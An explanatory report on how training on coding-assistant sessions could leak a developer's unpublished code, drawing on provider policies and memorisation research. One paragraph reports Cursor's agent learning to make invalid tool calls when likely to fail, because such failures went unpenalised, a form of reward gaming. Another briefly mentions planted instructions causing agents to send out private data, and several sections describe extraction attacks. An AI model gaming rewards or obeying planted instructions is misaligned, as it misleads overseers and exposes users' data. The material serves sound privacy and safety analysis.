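# Can training on coding-assistant sessions leak a developer's unpublished work, and how do opt-outs govern it?

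## The steps by which one developer's code could reach another

A coding assistant is a product that uses a language model to complete, write or edit code. Examples include GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Some features suggest the rest of a line as the developer types. Others, called agents, work through a whole project, opening files and running commands. The model normally runs on computers controlled by the provider, the company behind the assistant, so the developer's code has to be sent there before the assistant can use it.

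Several providers also train later models on this material unless the user opts out. GitHub adopted this policy for its individual Copilot plans in April 2026. Some of the material is unpublished work, meaning code, designs, results or ideas that their author has not made public. A model trained on such work might reproduce it for a stranger. The developer who shared it needs to know how likely such a leak is and whether opting out prevents it.

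### What the assistant sends

The prompt that reaches the model is usually much longer than what the developer typed. GitHub describes Copilot Chat as combining the user's input with context such as open files or repository data. With agents, the added text can be far longer than the request itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent works. A program on the developer's machine sends the model the request along with instructions, a list of available tools and the working directory. The model returns either a finished answer or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. A single turn can contain hundreds of these calls. The provider can therefore receive a file that the developer never pasted, and may have forgotten about, because the agent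 opened it while looking for something else.

Anthropic's guide to prompt caching explains that Claude Code resends the full context with each request, including earlier messages and tool results, because the model keeps nothing between requests. Everything that passes through the assistant (prompts, code shown to the model, outputs, edits, feedback) is interaction data. GitHub's list of what it may collect for training includes the code around the cursor, comments, file names, repository structure and navigation patterns. The list excludes private repositories "at rest", meaning code in storage, but that code becomes interaction data once Copilot processes it during a session.

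### What training does with it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence, and a separate procedure picks one. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights. During training, software compares the model's predictions with a training example and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The weights don't change when the model answers a prompt.

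Providers train coding models in stages. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a model that was first pre-trained on a very large and varied body of text, then trained further on nearly ten million code repositories. Next, the model was fine-tuned, which means it was trained on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well instead of training it to copy a given text.

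Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning pose quite different risks to a developer's unpublished code. GitHub fine-tuned the model behind its next-edit suggestions on editing sessions recorded from internal volunteers, training it to predict their edits. It then applied reinforcement learning, with a second model grading the suggestions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into reward signals and adjusts the model's weights to match. A reward carries much less of a developer's text than an example the model learns to reproduce, but the rewarded output may itself contain private code from the prompt.

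Even in fine-tuning, a model does not learn to reproduce every passage in its training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that training software regularly masks tokens when it computes the error, so the model is not trained to reproduce parts of the prompt. This gives coding sessions only limited protection, because an agent that rewrites a file repeats the private function in its own output, which masking the prompt does not cover.

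### The chain

Suppose that a developer, Mara, has spent two years on software for echo sounders and keeps this function in a private repository:

```python
def quillback_offset(depth_m):
    # correct for depth before smoothing, not after
    return 0.73194 * depth_m + 4.6
```

She made up the name, and the constant comes from her own measurements. Six things have to happen for another developer, Jonas, to receive the function through training.

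The assistant has to **capture** the function. When Mara asks for help with a crash elsewhere in the project, the assistant searches for related code and prints the file, which puts the function in the prompt. If she had never opened the project with an assistant, the later steps could not have happened.

The provider has to **keep** the session until it assembles the next training set. Retention is separate from training, and its length varies. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives five years for consumer accounts that allow training and 30 days for those that do not. At Cursor, a few hours could be enough, because Jackson and colleagues can ship an updated model as often as every five hours.

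Someone, or some automatic process, has to **select** the session for training. Providers discard a lot of data at this step. GitHub, for example, used model-based graders to remove ambiguous or uninformative samples from the training data for its next-edit model. The session also has to be used to train a model that other developers use. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. A model used only by that team would not write code for Jonas. The training opt-out, a setting or contract term that keeps a user's interaction data out of model training, is meant to stop the process at selection.

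The model then has to **memorise** the function. Most of what a model could learn from Mara's file is ordinary Python found in millions of other files, and she loses nothing if the model gets better at it. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, say a model has memorised a specific piece of training data only if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe the same property as the model assigning an unusually high probability to a particular training sequence.

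The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the function is 30 tokens long and the model gives the right token a probability of 99% at every step, it will produce the whole function about 74% of the time (0.99 to the 30th power). At 50% per token, it will do so about once in a billion attempts. The model can learn to predict tokens such as `return` from any Python file, but a high probability on the name and the digits of the constant has to come from Mara's code.

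*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) lists repetition among the clearest predictors of memorisation. This may increase the risk to Mara's code, because the agent resends the session history with each request. If it reads her file once, dozens of copies could end up in the provider's logs. Whether they all reach the training set depends on how the provider splits sessions into examples and removes duplicates.

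Next, Jonas's prompt has to lead the model to produce Mara's function. Typing `def quillback_` might well do it, but Jonas has never heard the name, so he just asks for a depth correction for an echo sounder. Many systems also pick tokens at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. If the model does output memorised text, word for word or nearly so, that is regurgitation, whether or not Jonas intended it. Extraction is when somebody deliberately chooses prompts to recover training text. The function's odd name would make a leak easy to recognise, but it also makes one hard to trigger by accident.

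Finally, the output has to **pass any filter** between the model and the user. Lemley and Cooper point out that a filter can keep memorised text from users while the text remains in the model. But a filter needs something to compare the output against. GitHub checks a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, against an index of public repositories on GitHub.com, and does not search private repositories. Even matches to public code are not always blocked, because users can allow them and, as GitHub notes, some products have no blocking mode. Mara's function would pass the filter because she never published it.

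The chance of a leak is thus a product as well:

P(leak) = P(captured) × P(kept) × P(selected) × P(memorised) × P(called up) × P(passes filter),

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened. One factor of zero is enough to make the whole zero, and an opt-out that really did keep the session out of every training set would settle the matter for this route. It also follows that a filter which lets everything private through says little about the overall risk if memorisation is rare. And a tiny figure for Mara's function is compatible with leaks happening somewhere, given how many private functions pass through these systems.

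### Exact text, near-copies and ideas

Jonas could receive Mara's function exactly as she wrote it. He could also receive this:

```python
def depth_correction(d):
    return d * 0.73194 + 4.6
```

A model can produce a program that does the same thing as a developer's code, with the same constant, even though no line matches hers. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) argues that definitions of memorisation based on exact matches miss such cases, and that English and code need different standards for what counts as memorised. This matters especially for code because renaming every variable doesn't change what the program does.

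Or Jonas might ask why his readings drift in deep water, and the assistant might advise him to correct for depth before smoothing. This advice would contain Mara's idea, but not her name for it, her constant or any of her code. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) sorts leaks from fine-tuning into verbatim, paraphrase and idea memorisation, but its "idea" category covers only output that condenses a training passage into fewer sentences or expands it. A developer would also worry about a method or result turning up in a different setting. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, comes closer to this concern by treating memorised facts and algorithms separately from memorised wording. It adds that a model which has memorised the text describing an algorithm has also, in a low-level form, memorised the algorithm.

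A leak becomes harder to prove the less it preserves the original wording. If every five-digit decimal were equally likely, the chance of 0.73194 appearing by coincidence would be one in 100,000. The advice to correct before smoothing may be the valuable part of Mara's work, but it could occur to any competent engineer and might be in a textbook.

### Routes that bypass training

If Jonas finds Mara's function on his screen, training is only one possible explanation. Many assistants search for documents while they answer and add what they find to the prompt. If Mara's company shares a search index with an outside contractor, or if she once accidentally published the repository, Jonas's assistant could retrieve the function and reproduce it exactly, even if no model's weights contain any of it.

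Shared caches reveal less. To save computation, providers store the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. If customers share a cache, an unusually quick reply can reveal that someone else has already sent that text. Another customer could use this to confirm a guess about Mara's code, but not to retrieve the code itself. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) treats cache sharing across organisations as a vulnerability, and some providers have stopped it.

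The remaining routes are more familiar from other online services. A software fault can show one customer's session in another customer's account. Staff may also see sessions. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, quote Google's notice that human reviewers read and annotate conversations with its Gemini assistant. An intruder can copy the stored logs. Mireshghallah and Li class provider breaches as leaks in which the model is not directly involved. They add a route specific to agents, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will process, causing it to send out private data.

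These routes can deliver a whole file, comments included, within minutes of the session. A leak through training can happen only after the model is updated, but Cursor updates its model so often that the delay may be short, so timing alone will not always show which kind of leak occurred. Opting out of training closes none of the other routes. It can reduce the risk from stolen logs if the provider also keeps data for less time after an opt-out, as Anthropic does for consumer accounts, because a thief cannot copy logs that the provider has already deleted.

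### Harm that nobody intended

Mara's work can leak without anyone intending to steal it. Jonas may accept the suggestion in good faith, build on it and publish, and Mara would then seem to have had the idea second. Credit in research goes largely to whoever publishes first, and she would struggle to show where his result came from, since neither of them can inspect what the provider trained on.

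A company may lose a trade secret this way. The law protects such information because it is secret, and even accidental disclosure can end that protection. Asking Jonas to delete the file will not necessarily restore the protection, particularly if others have received the same suggestion.

Credentials are different because only an exact copy does damage. A database password or access key works for whoever holds it, but one wrong character makes it useless. Keys also often have recognisable formats, so software can remove many of them. When users volunteer a session transcript after Claude Code's satisfaction survey (Anthropic rules out training on these transcripts), Anthropic redacts known key and token patterns before upload and leaves source code as it is. A filter of that kind would catch a typical access key in Mara's project but would miss 0.73194, which doesn't look like a key or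 token.

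## What coding assistants collect and how it is used in training

Most of what outsiders know about what coding assistants collect, and what is then used in training, comes from the providers. Their legal notices and help pages list what they may collect from a session, and their engineers sometimes publish accounts of how they trained a particular model. The notices usually cover more data than any training run the engineers describe, and the engineers who specify their training data mostly describe using their own colleagues' sessions.

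### GitHub's list and the phrase "at rest"

When GitHub announced its new policy for individual Copilot plans, it named seven types of interaction data it may collect and train on. If Mara uses Copilot and has not opted out, her session could supply the following.

| Type of data on GitHub's list | What it could contain from Mara's session |
|---|---|
| Outputs the user accepts or modifies | A suggested line in which she has replaced the model's constant with 0.73194 |
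| Inputs to Copilot, including code snippets shown to the model | Her question about the crash, and the file with `quillback_offset` in it |
| Code around the cursor | The function itself, if she is typing just above or below it |
| Comments and documentation | Her note to correct for depth before smoothing |
| File names, repository structure and navigation patterns | The layout of the project and the order in which she moves through it |
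| Interactions with features such as chat and inline suggestions | A record that she dismissed two suggestions and then opened the chat |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Her verdict on an answer |

The first row may be the most revealing. If Copilot suggests 0.7 and Mara changes it to 0.73194, her correction isolates information the model lacks. That makes it a valuable training example, and also the part of the session she would least like to share. GitHub does not explain what it does with modified outputs. Her comment is also sensitive, because it states the idea in plain English and a model could learn it without learning any of the code.

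GitHub's list excludes issues, discussions and private repositories "at rest". GitHub chose that phrase deliberately, because code from private repositories can still enter training through a session. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) explains that the contract now lets the company use private-repository content that a user gives to an AI feature as input. GitHub promises not to use other private-repository content.

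If Mara's repository has 200 files and Copilot processes three of them, the promise covers the other 197. It also covers the stored copies of those three, but that helps her little because GitHub may also hold their contents as interaction data.

GitHub may also share the data with its corporate affiliates, including Microsoft, which may use it to develop their own AI. GitHub promises that a user's opt-out will still apply when the data is shared, and that outside model companies will not receive the data for their own training. Still, Mara's function could reach Jonas through another Microsoft product, even if he does not use Copilot.

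### Conversations, codebases and edit histories

If someone on a consumer plan allows training, Anthropic may use the entire chat or coding session, including any content in it, and data from Claude for Chrome, its browser tool. It excludes raw content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as Google Drive. It also excludes raw content from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such links, even when they run on the user's own machine. But it may use anything the user copies directly into the conversation.

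Suppose Mara keeps her depth measurements in a Google Drive document. Anthropic excludes the raw text from training if Claude fetches the document through the connector, but may train on the same table if she pastes it into the session. The rule is less clear if Claude fetches the document and then writes a number from it, such as 0.73194, into a function, because the function is part of the conversation but the number came through the connector. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers project files, since Claude Code can read those from disk without a connector.

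Other providers' terms cover more of the project. OpenAI may train on content from Codex, and its *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a separate setting, "Include environments", for additional context from the environments Codex works in. *How your data is used to improve model performance*, also from OpenAI, calls this training on "full environments". When Privacy Mode is off, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to store and train on "codebase data" as well as prompts, snippets and editor actions. The overview does not define "codebase data". According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, Cursor also passes prompts and code context to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so one session can put Mara's file on the servers of two companies.

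JetBrains, which makes programming editors, collects edit history and terminal use from people who share detailed data with it. JetBrains' *Product Data Collection and Usage Notice* also lists the full text of what the editor sends to a language model and of the model's replies. An edit history could preserve a version of Mara's function that she deleted after ten minutes and never saved to any repository, public or private.

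Google's wording is the hardest to interpret. In its terms for Antigravity, its agent-based coding product, Google defines "Interactions" as user data, interaction data, related metadata and feedback, and says it may use all of these to improve its machine learning technologies. In the Google developer forum thread *Antigravity data training opt out*, a user complained that a similar description in the product's settings did not make clear whether Google trains on prompts and repository code. In the terms quoted in that thread, Google promised not to collect prompts, content or model responses from Google Workspace and Google Cloud customers, which suggests that it did collect them from everyone else.

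### What cleaning removes

Providers say they clean this material. GitHub describes filters that detect and remove sensitive data, and de-identifies or aggregates personal data "when possible". Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes automated processes that "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". When a user rates an answer, Anthropic also separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets, and JetBrains (2025) lists filtering, anonymisation and access controls. None of the four gives an error rate in these documents.

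JetBrains' descriptions of the data it collects are also hard to reconcile. In *Better AI Depends on Better Data* (2025), JetBrains promises to make sure that users share no sensitive or personal information, but its collection notice warns that the data may contain personal, business or project-specific information. Perhaps the promise refers to the data after filtering and the warning to the data before it, but developers cannot check how much the filter catches.

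Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave Mara's work alone. Suppose her file begins with her name and a password for the server that stores her readings. After cleaning, it might look like this:

```python
# author: [NAME REMOVED]
SERVER_PASSWORD = "[SECRET REMOVED]"

def quillback_offset(depth_m):
    # correct for depth before smoothing, not after
    return 0.73194 * depth_m + 4.6
```

De-identification helps hide that Mara wrote the code, but it doesn't protect the code itself, which is what she is worried about. Removing her name could even make it harder for the provider to find and delete her examples later.

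A provider could in principle filter out unpublished code by comparing each function with public code and discarding any without a match. But unpublished code is part of what makes real sessions valuable as training data. JetBrains says that most models learn from the same public datasets and perform poorly on the complex codebases of professional developers. Providers may care more about how developers work than about specific details such as a constant in their code, but recorded sessions include those details too.

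### Learning from edits

GitHub's work on next-edit suggestions shows why a company with access to millions of repositories still wants recordings of people editing code. The team first trained a model on internal pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for review. This model did worse than an ordinary language model, as it tended not to alter unfinished code and often suggested nothing. Pull requests leave out the intermediate edits, the order in which developers made them and the attempts they abandoned, so the team switched to recorded sessions from internal volunteers. A small, carefully chosen set of these sessions produced better models than a larger, less carefully chosen one.

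Drafts and abandoned attempts are more useful than finished code for this kind of training, and they are also what a developer is least likely to have published. The model learned to imitate the volunteers' edits, so if Mara had been a volunteer, it could have learned her correction to the constant.

GitHub reports that developers accepted suggestions at a rate 10.0% higher after this model's April release, 23.2% higher after its May release and 26.5% higher after its November release, each time compared with the model then in use. These figures are weak evidence of the value of session data, because the team also changed the prompts, the underlying model and the number of suggestions. The May model showed 18.8% fewer suggestions than its predecessor. If that figure and the 23.2% are both relative changes, and the acceptance rate is per suggestion shown, developers accepted almost exactly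 as many suggestions as before (0.812 × 1.232 = 1.00).

GitHub said in its policy announcement that it had been adding interaction data from Microsoft employees to its training for about a year and had seen "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. It gave no figures and did not describe the training method. JetBrains ran a similar trial on its own staff's data and called the results promising, also without figures. Both companies were asking users for data at the time, so they had a reason to present the results favourably.

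The GitHub team lists public, internal and synthetic code among the training data for its completions model, but does not list customers' sessions. The model brought a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more accepted characters that stayed in the code. The team warns that acceptance rate is a poor target by itself, since a model can raise it by offering short, simple suggestions.

### Learning from reactions

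Cursor applies reinforcement learning to Tab, its autocomplete feature, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the scoring. A suggestion that the user accepts earns 0.75, one that the user rejects earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

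0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

To update the model, the training software calculates for each suggestion

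reward × gradient of log P(suggestion | state of the user's code),

and it averages the result over many suggestions. The gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that suggestion more probable. A positive reward moves them that way and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

The calculation needs the reward, the text of the suggestion and the code that prompted it. If Mara accepts a completion that repeats her function's name and constant, the update pushes the model towards producing those tokens in similar code. The update averages over a great many examples, so a single acceptance may have a tiny effect.

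An editor needs very little software to record a user's reaction to a suggestion, and the user doesn't have to click a rating button. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method in which the editor reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab. It reports a rejection if the user does something else or lets ten seconds pass.

Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer that they rejected. Much of the improvement seems to have come from learning when not to make a suggestion, which should not depend on memorizing any developer's algorithm.

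Training agents requires signals that take longer to arrive. For Composer, the model behind Cursor's agent, Jackson and colleagues use billions of tokens of user interactions in each training cycle. In a test on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor's software has to check the code again later to detect whether an edit has stayed, so collection can continue after the agent has finished.

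A session can also enter training because it went badly. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, so Composer received no penalty for these calls and learned to make them when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

Another approach uses preference data, which records which of several answers people prefer. A provider can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, then use it to score the coding model's answers. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) describes how the coding-assistant company Augment Code trained a reward model on developers' ordinary work instead, because it decided that stopping them to compare answers would be too disruptive. Its system captured the full contents of a repository and the state of the editor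 at regular intervals, along with each change to the text. Augment used internal data and open-source contributions from users who had opted in, and says that it never trains on customers' proprietary code.

Dong likens the gain to doubling the size of the model. The post gives conflicting figures for how much extra data would have had the same effect, with ten times as much in its summary and twice as much in a chart caption. In a later ranking of its improvements, Augment Code credits this training with a 1.3% gain and attributes the largest gain, 2.6%, to "edit events", which give the model the developer's recent edits as context. An assistant can use Mara's edits as context to help her without a provider training a shared model on them.

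Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* does not specify whether users' sessions were in the training data for its retrained autocomplete model. It reports that the company tested the model on its users, and that the model predicts 54% more characters at the same acceptance rate.

### People who read the prompts

Some preference data comes from paid reviewers who read what users wrote. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report on leaked documents, describes OpenAI hiring hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes including whole conversations. Contractors read each prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several generated replies. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share the content.

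The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person may live. OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. OpenAI warns in its description of the filter that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and make mistakes when it has little context. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

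Cox's report concerns ChatGPT conversations and does not show that the same contractors read Codex sessions. Google is more explicit about human review in its coding tools. Its Antigravity terms allow employees and contractors to review Interactions, and the *Gemini Privacy Notice* extends the company's warning about human reviewers to prompts and output in its Android Studio editor.

A human reviewer poses a different kind of risk to Mara than a model does. Training might never store her function in the model's weights, but a reviewer who knows sonar could understand her comment about smoothing after reading it once, even if her name had been removed from the prompt.

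### What the documents omit

No provider discussed here states what share of eligible sessions it selects for training or how many times it trains on each one. If one company trained once on one in a thousand sessions and another trained five times on one in ten, the average eligible session would be used 0.001 times at the first and 0.5 times at the second, a 500-fold difference. Either practice would be consistent with what GitHub and Anthropic have published.

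GitHub does not specify how it will use each type of data on its list. An accepted suggestion could be used as text for a model to imitate, or only as a positive rating of the model's output. The engineering posts describe both methods, but GitHub has not confirmed that it will use customers' sessions the same way it used volunteers' sessions. GitHub also sets no maximum length for a "snippet".

According to Cursor's posts, the training method for Tab needs suggestions from the current version of the model. Old examples therefore soon lose their usefulness, and training probably makes few passes over each one. Mara could still produce a fresh example tomorrow by accepting the same line again. Tab would receive roughly 25 to 33 million requests in the hour and a half to two hours that each training step takes, and Jackson and colleagues do not report how many of them go into the update.

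## Theory and controlled experiments on memorised code

Providers do not publish how often their models memorise users' sessions. The best figures on memorisation come from researchers who train a model on text they have chosen and then try to extract it.

### How researchers test for memorisation

The standard test splits a training example in two and gives the model the first part, called the prefix. The example counts as extractable if the model continues with the true next tokens. Most studies use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so each example gets a yes or no.

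A single greedy test can mislead when a product picks its tokens at random. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example in which greedy decoding went wrong at one token, because the true token was only the second most probable. Random sampling produced the whole 50-token passage 16.2% of the time. They therefore ask how likely a passage is to appear at least once in several attempts. If one sample reproduces it with probability q, then n independent samples do so at least once with probability

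1 − (1 − q)^n.

If a model has a q = 0.001 chance of producing a memorised passage on each try, the chance that it does so at least once in n = 1,000 independent tries is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A single test would therefore almost certainly miss a passage that is more likely than not to appear in a thousand tries. The probability is the same if a thousand developers each ask once.

Hayes and colleagues compared the two measures on 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. With the 2.8-billion-weight version, greedy decoding recovered 1.3% of the passages, while random sampling could recover up to 9.04% given enough attempts. Luck explains little of this, because after 500,000 attempts per passage, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of having appeared, against 0.3% of emails the model had never seen. But the greedy rate is too high for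 someone who samples only once or twice, since it took more than 17 samples per passage before the share with an even chance of appearing matched that rate.

These extraction rates are a much better guide to what a model has stored than to what a stranger will come across, because they are all based on prompting with the exact 50 tokens that came before the passage. Jonas would have to type the lines above Mara's function as she wrote them, which a stranger rarely does. If his own wording gives the function a probability of one in a billion, a thousand attempts raise the chance of producing it only to about one in a million.

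### The same code through different kinds of training

Pappu, Porter and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind (2024) ran the experiment closest to Mara's situation. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, they exposed models to the same code at different stages of training and compared how much the models memorised.

A larger model, Gemini Ultra, wrote 6,554 Python programs for the study, all on cryptographic tasks so that they would resemble sensitive code. The team used about 3,500 to test whether a model could reproduce a randomly chosen line. The other 2,992 each opened a file. In about half of these, the team replaced the file path with one of 100 invented paths, such as `/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX`, to stand in for personal information. Each invented path appeared in about 15 programs.

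To score a model, the team gave it the surrounding code and compared its greedy output with the missing target text. An example counted as memorised if the output was within a 10% edit distance of the original and a control model that had not trained on these programs failed the same test. The control matters because code is predictable enough that a good model will often complete a line correctly without having seen it. The team also discarded targets shorter than ten tokens and targets that a model could copy from the prompt.

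| How the model encountered the code | Model | Code lines memorised | Invented paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on it directly | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on it | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference training | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference training | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The figures in the second row are so much lower because the coding model never trains on the labelled answer. A separate reward model trains on it and gives the coding model only a score. Direct preference training uses no reward model and trains the coding model directly on the preferred and rejected texts. The results for the two methods are not directly comparable, because the team used Gemini models for one and Gemma models for the other. The low figures for file paths also show that direct preference training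 did not expose everything equally.

Pappu and colleagues also tested whether a model memorises the prompts used in reinforcement learning. It memorised fewer than 0.5% of them after 70 passes through the data. The rate rose when the researchers let the model drift further from its starting point, but stayed below 1% with the larger Gemini Pro and on other datasets, including ordinary English.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably erase what a model had memorised earlier. One fine-tuned model had memorised 319 of the code examples, and it retained between 43% and 47% of them after reinforcement learning on other data. The abstract's "majority" fits the file paths better than the code. The model reproduced the invented file paths in 54.8% of cases before this training and in 12.6% to 54.8% afterwards, depending on how strongly the team penalised it for drifting from its earlier behaviour.

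Mara's risk therefore depends heavily on how a provider uses her session. GitHub fine-tuned its next-edit model on volunteers' edits, the kind of training that led to 17.6% memorisation. Cursor's use of accepted and rejected suggestions looks more like the reinforcement learning that led to 0.9%. However, the original lines played no direct part in reinforcement learning in the Google experiment, whereas Cursor's model is rewarded for the text Mara accepts. Pappu and colleagues did not measure how well a model memorises its own rewarded outputs.

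### Later work on reinforcement learning

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models to answer factual questions and rewarded only the final answer. If a model made a false statement in its reasoning but answered correctly, the reward applied to the whole text, including the false statement. After one pass through the questions, the models were 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose such statements in a multiple-choice test, compared with a rise of 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. Whether the model had retracted the statement in its reasoning made almost no difference.

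A coding agent might likewise mention Mara's constant while looking for a bug, decide that it is irrelevant, and earn a reward for the eventual fix. But picking a statement from four options is far easier than producing five digits unprompted. The models also generated the false statements themselves, so they must already have given them some probability. A number from a private file would not have had that advantage.

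*Extracting alignment data in open models* reports recovering questions used in reinforcement learning from one open model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by prompting it with little more than the markers that open a conversation. Some training questions appeared word for word among 100,000 outputs. Training had raised the probability of some questions about a millionfold, from about 10^-11 to 10^-5, but at 10^-5 it would still take about 69,000 samples to have an even chance of seeing a given question. The method also requires control over the conversation markers, which companies with closed models do not normally give their users.

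On average, reinforcement learning seems to leave only faint traces of the problems used in training. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), researchers mixed 64 mathematics problems into a set of 640 prompts for reinforcement learning and tried to tell them from 64 held-back problems. They were much less successful than with a fine-tuned model and attribute this to the reward, which never refers to the text of the reference solution. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise finds that exposure shows up more in how a model behaves on a prompt than in how well it fits a fixed text. A model could therefore get better at problems like Mara's without being able to reproduce her file.

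Reinforcement learning can also bring out text that a model memorised earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked models for 200 real email addresses that could not be guessed from the owner's name. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 15.5% of them before reinforcement learning on trivia questions that contained no email addresses, and 37% afterwards. It never produced the invented addresses that the researchers included as a check, so it was recalling addresses and not just guessing more freely.

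This is compatible with the Google result, in which memorised text survived or faded. Pappu and colleagues followed examples that the model could already recite, so they could not have detected text that became recitable later, whereas Zhang and Mireshghallah also counted addresses that the model had stored but did not at first produce. A provider that tests a model for leaks straight after fine-tuning could miss text that a later round of training makes easier to extract.

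### Repetition, dilution and forgetting

How often a passage occurs in the training data has a very large effect on whether a model memorises it. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the open coding model StarCoder2 on 20,000 public Java files, with three passes through the data. They then supplied 100 tokens from a file and checked whether the model produced the next 50 exactly.

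| Copies in the fine-tuning data | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 15 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Two | 23.7% | 23.8% | 35.2% |
| Three | 45.1% | 45.0% | 54.4% |
| More than three | 63.1% | 57.8% | 60.9% |

The models could complete some of these passages before fine-tuning. For passages with a single copy, fine-tuning raised the largest model's completion rate by 5.2 percentage points and the smallest's by 2.5. The rate also depended on what the passages contained. Among those with three copies, the largest model reproduced 69% of the licence notices but only 39% of the program logic.

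If Mara's function entered a fine-tuning set like this one exactly once, around 5% would be a reasonable first guess at the chance of memorisation. But resending session history can leave many copies in the provider's logs. If even three survive the removal of duplicates, the chance would be far higher, judging by the table.

Memorisation also depends on the size of the training set and the order of the data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained a family of models from scratch after inserting chosen passages between one and 256 times. They assigned the number of copies at random, so they could attribute differences in memorisation to repetition rather than to the kind of text. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised a passage less than models trained on 100 billion. The finished model had not memorised passages that appeared only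 in the first quarter of training, but it had memorised passages that appeared only in the last quarter more than those spread throughout.

Code models, too, become less able to reproduce earlier training data when they are trained on new data. Before fine-tuning, the largest StarCoder2 model could complete 45.5% of a sample of repeated passages from its original training data. One pass through the new Java files cut this to 14.5%.

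These results suggest that sessions are less likely to leak if a provider mixes them into a very large training set early on than if it fine-tunes on a small set just before release. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the greater exposure of fine-tuning data to smaller datasets and repeated passes. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on interaction data usually come late in training, which is worse for Mara. If a provider updates its model every few hours, her function may be easiest to extract soon after her session and become harder to extract as the model trains on newer sessions. The email experiment is a reason not to rely on this.

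### Extracting conversations from task bots

When training on conversations, software often masks the user's messages so that the model doesn't learn to write them. Details from those messages can still leak, as task bots, which handle jobs such as booking a restaurant, show. The bot keeps a running summary of what the customer wants, including details such as a name, a time and a phone number. It is trained to write this summary, but not the customer's messages.

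Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, recovered the summaries without having the conversations behind them. They generated many candidates, ranked them by how likely each was to come from the training data, and checked the top 100. When the attack started without any part of a real summary, up to 67% of the individual details and up to 26% of the complete summaries were genuine. When it started with part of a summary as a prefix, the best results were 100% and over 70%. These percentages are the share of top-ranked guesses that were right, not the share of customers exposed. The attack needs the model's token probabilities, which some services hide.

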